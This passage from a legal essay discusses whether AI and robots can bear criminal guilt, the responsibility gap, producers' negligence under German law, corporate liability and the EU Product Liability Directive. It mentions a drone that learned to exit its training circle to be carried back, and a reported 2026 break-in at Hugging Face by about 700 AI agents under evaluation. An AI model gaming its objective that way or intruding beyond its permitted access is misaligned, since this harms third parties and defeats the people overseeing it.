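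Spilgies also objects that Quarck assumes the need for punishment instead of proving it. Harm by a robot shakes trust in a norm only if people already see the robot as someone capable of defying the norm. Otherwise they see an accident. Quarck's reasoning would equally justify punishing small children, who also do harm for which nobody may be to blame. Quarck himself agrees, when he criticises the functional concept of guilt, that the public can need punishment only where it can attribute guilt. This objection is hard to answer. Spilgies also points to restorative procedures and technical safeguards as alternatives that Quarck does not discuss.

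Spilgies also makes a less convincing complaint, that Quarck calls AI controllable when he wants to calm fears, undetermined when he needs to establish guilt, and open to reprogramming when he discusses punishment. Spilgies objects that nobody can reprogram a machine that is unpredictable by nature, but engineers regularly retrain systems whose individual outputs they cannot predict. The real tension is between correcting a machine and blaming it, as in Hilgendorf's chapter. Quarck praises reprogramming for its "maximum effect" on later behaviour, but near the end of the book he doubts whether it would be a criminal punishment and suggests that it might be a measure instead, which would not require guilt.

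### Ability or attribution

The main question is whether guilt is an ability that the offender has or a status that other people confer. If it is an ability, the evidence has to be about the machine itself, and public opinion is irrelevant. If it is a status, the evidence is how society regards the machine, so a robot with no inner life might be capable of guilt, while a thoughtful one that nobody took seriously would not be.

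Spilgies, Gleß and Weigend all reject guilt for present-day robots, so their disagreement currently matters less than one might expect. Spilgies argues from attribution: people currently recognise only other human beings as equals who can call a norm into question. He would reconsider if people came to see humanoid robots as others like themselves. Gleß and Weigend would reconsider if robots could assess their own conduct morally. A friendly household robot might meet Spilgies's condition long before it met theirs, because people readily credit machines with human motives. Computer scientists call this the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychotherapist.

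Public attitudes are relevant evidence under the attribution theory. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) measured some of them in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, an online study of 3,315 US residents. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The agent was either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants then rated the agent on four-point scales for responsibility, punishment and awareness of what it was doing. A replication with 244 people, chosen to match the population, gave similar results.

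| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI programs and robots | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants thus wanted to punish machines about three fifths as much as humans, though they thought machines had very little awareness. Those who judged a machine also rated several statements about punishing it, on a scale from disagreement to agreement with zero in the middle. On average, they disagreed that punishment would give the machine what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it (−0.75), but agreed that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay a fine. Opinions varied widely, and a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for machines.

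These results raise some problems for both sides. Spilgies believes there is no need for punishment because the public sees only a machine, yet many participants wanted to punish something they considered barely aware. Simmler and Markwalder's argument requires people not only to want punishment but also to regard the machine as an equal whose offence puts a norm in doubt. Participants who denied it awareness and property were hardly treating it as an equal. The survey did not test Quarck's claim that people lose trust in the law when a machine goes unpunished. The participants were also American, and Germans might answer differently because the United States has had corporate criminal liability for more than a century.

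Hilgendorf looked for a practical need for robot guilt in the wish to change a robot's behaviour. Lima and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.02) between believing that a machine could reform and wanting to punish it. The wish to punish was stronger among people who thought punishment would deter the machine (0.34) or serve as retribution (0.28).

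## Who answers when no human is guilty

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who proposed a criminal law for robots in 2008, described the underlying problem in a 2004 article and called it the responsibility gap. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only as far as they control it, and that control requires knowing how the machine will behave and being able to influence it. The maker of a conventional machine has this knowledge and passes it on in the manual. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it works by, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Neither therefore has enough control to be responsible, and the machine is not responsible either.

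Weigend retells the story of a drone that engineers trained to stay inside a circle and head for the centre. Whenever it flew out, somebody switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, which nobody had intended. Weigend adds that gaps can also arise without learning, because so many people in different firms work on an AI product that investigators may not find the source of a defect, let alone a person to blame. Somebody may well be guilty in such a case, whereas Matthias had in mind cases where nobody is.

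In 2016 John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, described a narrower "retribution gap". He argued that people who see serious harm want to punish someone who deserves it, and that as robots do more of the harm, there will more often be nobody who does. Compensation does not satisfy this wish. Danaher feared that the public would then demand a scapegoat, such as a programmer who had done nothing wrong. The American survey by Lima and colleagues supports his claim about the wish to punish, since many participants wanted to punish machines they considered barely aware. But this wish does not show that anyone ought to be punished, and Danaher also thought the gap might be a reason to rely less on retribution.

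### Negligence by makers, programmers and users

A programmer who deliberately makes a robot injure someone is easy to hold liable under German criminal law, because the robot is just her tool. Carelessness is a crime only where a statute expressly says so, as the Criminal Code does for negligent homicide and negligent bodily injury. If a delivery robot breaks a shop window because its owner was careless, nobody has committed a crime, and hardly anyone considers that a gap in the law.

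Gless and colleagues explain that a defendant is guilty of negligent homicide or injury only if a court can attribute the harm to the defendant's conduct, and the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take the care needed to avert it. A woman who touches a wire and sets off a hidden bomb is not negligent if she had no reason to suspect the wire. A train driver who cannot stop in time to avoid hitting a child on the tracks is not negligent either.

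Matthias's argument looks weaker under this test. Gless and colleagues compare the maker of a learning robot to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why he had to keep it locked up. But if it is enough to foresee that a learning machine might do some kind of harm, its maker is negligent whenever it does any, which would in effect be strict liability.

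Beck, in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* ("The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility through Digitalisation and Learning Systems", 2020), illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving taxi. Its sensors do not react to a lorry standing across the road with the sun shining on its white tarpaulin. The taxi hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian. The programmer had never thought of such a situation. He could certainly have foreseen that self-driving cars would injure somebody some day, but hardly this accident. Beck thinks lawyers will have to decide how concrete foreseeability must be, and should consider how likely, serious and specific the danger was.

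In slides for a lecture on automated driving, Hilgendorf (2015) named the breach of the duty of care as the core problem of criminal responsibility. Courts already have rules on what this duty requires of producers. Before selling a product, a producer must test it adequately and make sure it meets current scientific and technical standards. Afterwards, the producer must monitor complaints, warn customers, recall defective products and, if necessary, stop selling them. According to Gless and colleagues, a producer who ignores reports of accidents can be guilty of homicide or bodily injury by omission, even if it was lawful to put the product on the market.

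The Federal Court of Justice's leather-spray decision of 1990 is cited as the leading case. People had fallen ill after using a shoe spray, and the managers had not recalled it. The judges could rule out other causes, so they found that the spray had caused the illness even though nobody had identified the harmful substance. A court therefore need not understand the inside of a neural network to find that a machine caused an injury.

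It is harder to establish what an individual programmer did wrong. German courts hold top management responsible for everything in a firm, while employees mainly have to organise their own area and pass on information. But each of them may normally trust colleagues to do their jobs. Ibold points out that courts cannot blame an employee for missing something her role did not require her to know or her specialism did not enable her to know. The more a firm divides up knowledge about an AI product, the more often everyone in it will have this excuse.

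Beck argues that a driver who had to check everything an automated car did would have to concentrate as hard as if she were driving, which would make automation pointless. Beck cites estimates that a person who is only supervising needs between 6 and 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. A user who is asleep while the car drives itself isn't legally driving, so he could be guilty only of failing to intervene, and only if he had a duty to do so. Beck concludes that the harder it is, psychologically or physically, for a person to overrule a machine, the less a court should attribute the result to that person.

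The remaining limit on negligence is permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), the danger that the law tolerates because an activity is useful. In 2014, 3,377 people died in traffic accidents on German roads, mostly through human error, and nobody proposes to convict car makers for selling cars. Beck says the limit for autonomous systems should depend on how useful they are and to whom, how far the people involved can control them, and whether those people have used every available means of reducing the danger. She would tolerate less risk to uninvolved people than to users who have chosen to take it.

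### The Aschaffenburg accident

German lawyers often discuss these questions using a 2012 accident near Aschaffenburg, in Bavaria, which Hilgendorf has described in several of his writings on automated driving. A driver had a stroke on the way into the town of Alzenau and lost control of his car. It would probably have run off the road before it reached the houses, but the lane-keeping system reportedly steered it back into its lane. The car continued into Alzenau at high speed and killed a young woman and her child.

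The driver was not negligent unless he had some warning of the stroke and drove anyway. The programmers' case is more interesting because the system seems to have worked perfectly. It corrected a car that was drifting out of its lane, as it was supposed to. The programmers could probably have foreseen the danger, at least in general terms, since drivers do sometimes lose consciousness. Beck cites a January 2012 newspaper headline that strokes at the wheel are "not rare". A prosecutor would also have to prove that the car would have stopped harmlessly without the system, which depends on reconstructing something that never happened.

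The producer's liability thus depends on the duty of care. Hilgendorf treats the case as one of permitted risk. A producer who sells a useful system is not negligent merely because it will occasionally do harm that nobody can entirely prevent, as long as the producer has done everything reasonable to keep the danger small. Lane-keeping systems prevent many accidents, so he does not conclude that producers must stop selling them.

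One can object that, on Beck's criteria, the tolerated risk to the woman and her child should be low because they had not agreed to it and were not using the car. But pedestrians also benefit when fewer cars swerve onto the pavement. A better criticism is that what counts as "everything reasonable" changes over time. Once producers know of such an accident, their duty to monitor their products requires them to look for a remedy, such as a function that detects an unresponsive driver and stops the car. Such functions are now on the market, so a firm that left one out today without good reason would find it harder to rely on permitted risk than the producer did in 2012.

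### Whether a gap remains

In traffic, criminal law has mainly imposed duties on human drivers. Gless and Wohlers (2019), in *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, ask whether a gap opens when those drivers disappear and, if so, how to close it. Wohlers (2016) had already discussed the problem in *Individualverkehr im 21. Jahrhundert* ("Private Transport in the 21st Century"). One possible answer is that there is always a human behind the machine. Lohmann, whose 2021 book Ibold discusses, argues that even a machine capable of guilt would usually have an excuse, because its unlawful conduct would result from a technical malfunction caused by the developer. That is plausible for a badly tested car, but a developer can cause a malfunction without being careless, and in Aschaffenburg there was apparently no malfunction.

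Gless and colleagues reject a general exemption for the people behind a robot. They warn that if the robot's "decision" relieved those people of responsibility, victims would face a responsibility gap and the public might turn against robots. But they would limit the duty of care to using the best available knowledge and technology in building, testing and monitoring. If a robot still goes wrong, they would attribute the harm to "society", which has accepted the remaining risk in return for the benefits. They would be stricter with toys than with self-driving cars, because toys are less useful.

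Gless and colleagues prefer to say that the careful producer has done no wrong. Some German lawyers would instead say that permitted risk justifies the harm. Gless and colleagues think this would be hard to explain to a victim, who would hear that an out-of-control car had injured him rightfully. It is also hard to say when society accepted the risk. In 2016 they thought that people did not yet regard a dangerous robot as an ordinary hazard of life, like a falling tree. Beck calls for a public debate about the limits and warns against leaving them to industrial standards, which may reflect the interests of the companies that wrote them.

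Ibold finds that gaps remain under present law, but she attributes them to problems of proof rather than to a shift of responsibility from humans to machines. Knowledge is divided within firms, and the law requires a link between the breach of duty and the harm. In a case from 1957, a lorry driver overtook a drunken cyclist too closely and killed him. The Federal Court of Justice did not hold the driver responsible for the death, because the cyclist might have died even if the lorry had kept its distance. Similarly, a firm that skipped a safety test can argue that its AI system might have passed the test and still failed later. Some scholars would convict if the breach merely increased the risk. Ibold agrees that this would work but considers it an illegitimate reading of the law.

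Her diagnosis is more convincing than Matthias's for most current systems. If somebody was careless and nobody can prove it, the law has failed in its purpose. But the guilt principle requires an acquittal when everybody was careful, and calling that a gap is misleading unless one already believes that every death deserves a punishment. In practice, the two cases are hard to tell apart, and a company that keeps poor records can make the first look like the second.

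### Three ways to close it

Punishing the robot would at most give the public a verdict that someone wronged the victim. It would not compensate anyone, and Beck considers such punishment politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future. Ibold adds that it would shift responsibility away from the producers, whom people can still expect to take care. Convicting a robot would not legally protect its producer, but a prosecutor who already has a culprit has less reason to spend years investigating the producer.

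Weigend proposes that countries with corporate criminal liability extend it to harm caused by AI systems that companies control and benefit from. The company's own fault would lie in bad organisation, such as training the robot poorly or failing to monitor its learning. He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog does but can train and supervise it. He doesn't think a company can take over a robot's guilt as it might a manager's, because the robot has none. Without such liability, he warns, firms might replace employees with robots to escape punishment.

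The new rule would apply when even experts cannot explain an accident, when several causes combined, or when a machine learned harmful behavior on its own. But Weigend also requires proof that the company was at least negligent and could have avoided the harm with proper care. Both conditions can be met if, for example, the prosecution shows that the firm never checked what its cars were learning. A careful company would go unpunished, so his proposal closes the gap that arises when many people contribute to a harm, but not the one Matthias described. Weigend accepts this because strict criminal liability would discourage useful technology. A legislature would also have to decide which firm answers for an automated car: the designer, the manufacturer, the software firm, the seller or the corporate owner.

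Ibold would make proof easier still, but would not call the result punishment. She favours fines, modelled on those in European competition law, for companies that break the technical rules of the EU's AI Act. A firm could not then escape by pointing to confusion within its own organisation. Either scheme might shield individuals, since prosecutors can fine a company more easily than they can find the manager who ignored a warning. Critics of corporate punishment add that shareholders and employees bear the cost.

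The last option is to leave the matter to civil law, which can make people pay without blaming them. Hilgendorf notes in his slides that section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a car liable for accidents regardless of fault. After an accident like the one in Alzenau, the family would have a claim even if no one had been careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, strengthens claims against producers. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. They can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant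 need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, though the company can rebut the presumption. A producer can still argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

These rules address the problem of proof that Ibold describes, at least for compensation, but not Danaher's retribution gap. A rich company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, or insure against them, without anyone there having to explain what went wrong. Weigend still regards accepting some risks and compensating victims through insurance as a serious alternative to criminal liability, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their robots safe. Those reasons are stronger for a car maker with a reputation to lose than for a firm whose victims never learn which system harmed them.

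### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

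The state thus pursued the company, and its allegation resembles the German test for negligence, although this is a lawsuit and not a prosecution. A German prosecutor would have had little basis for charges, because breaking into a computer system is a crime in Germany only if it is intentional, so carelessness in supervising the agents would not be enough. The new EU directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position either, because only natural persons can claim under it.
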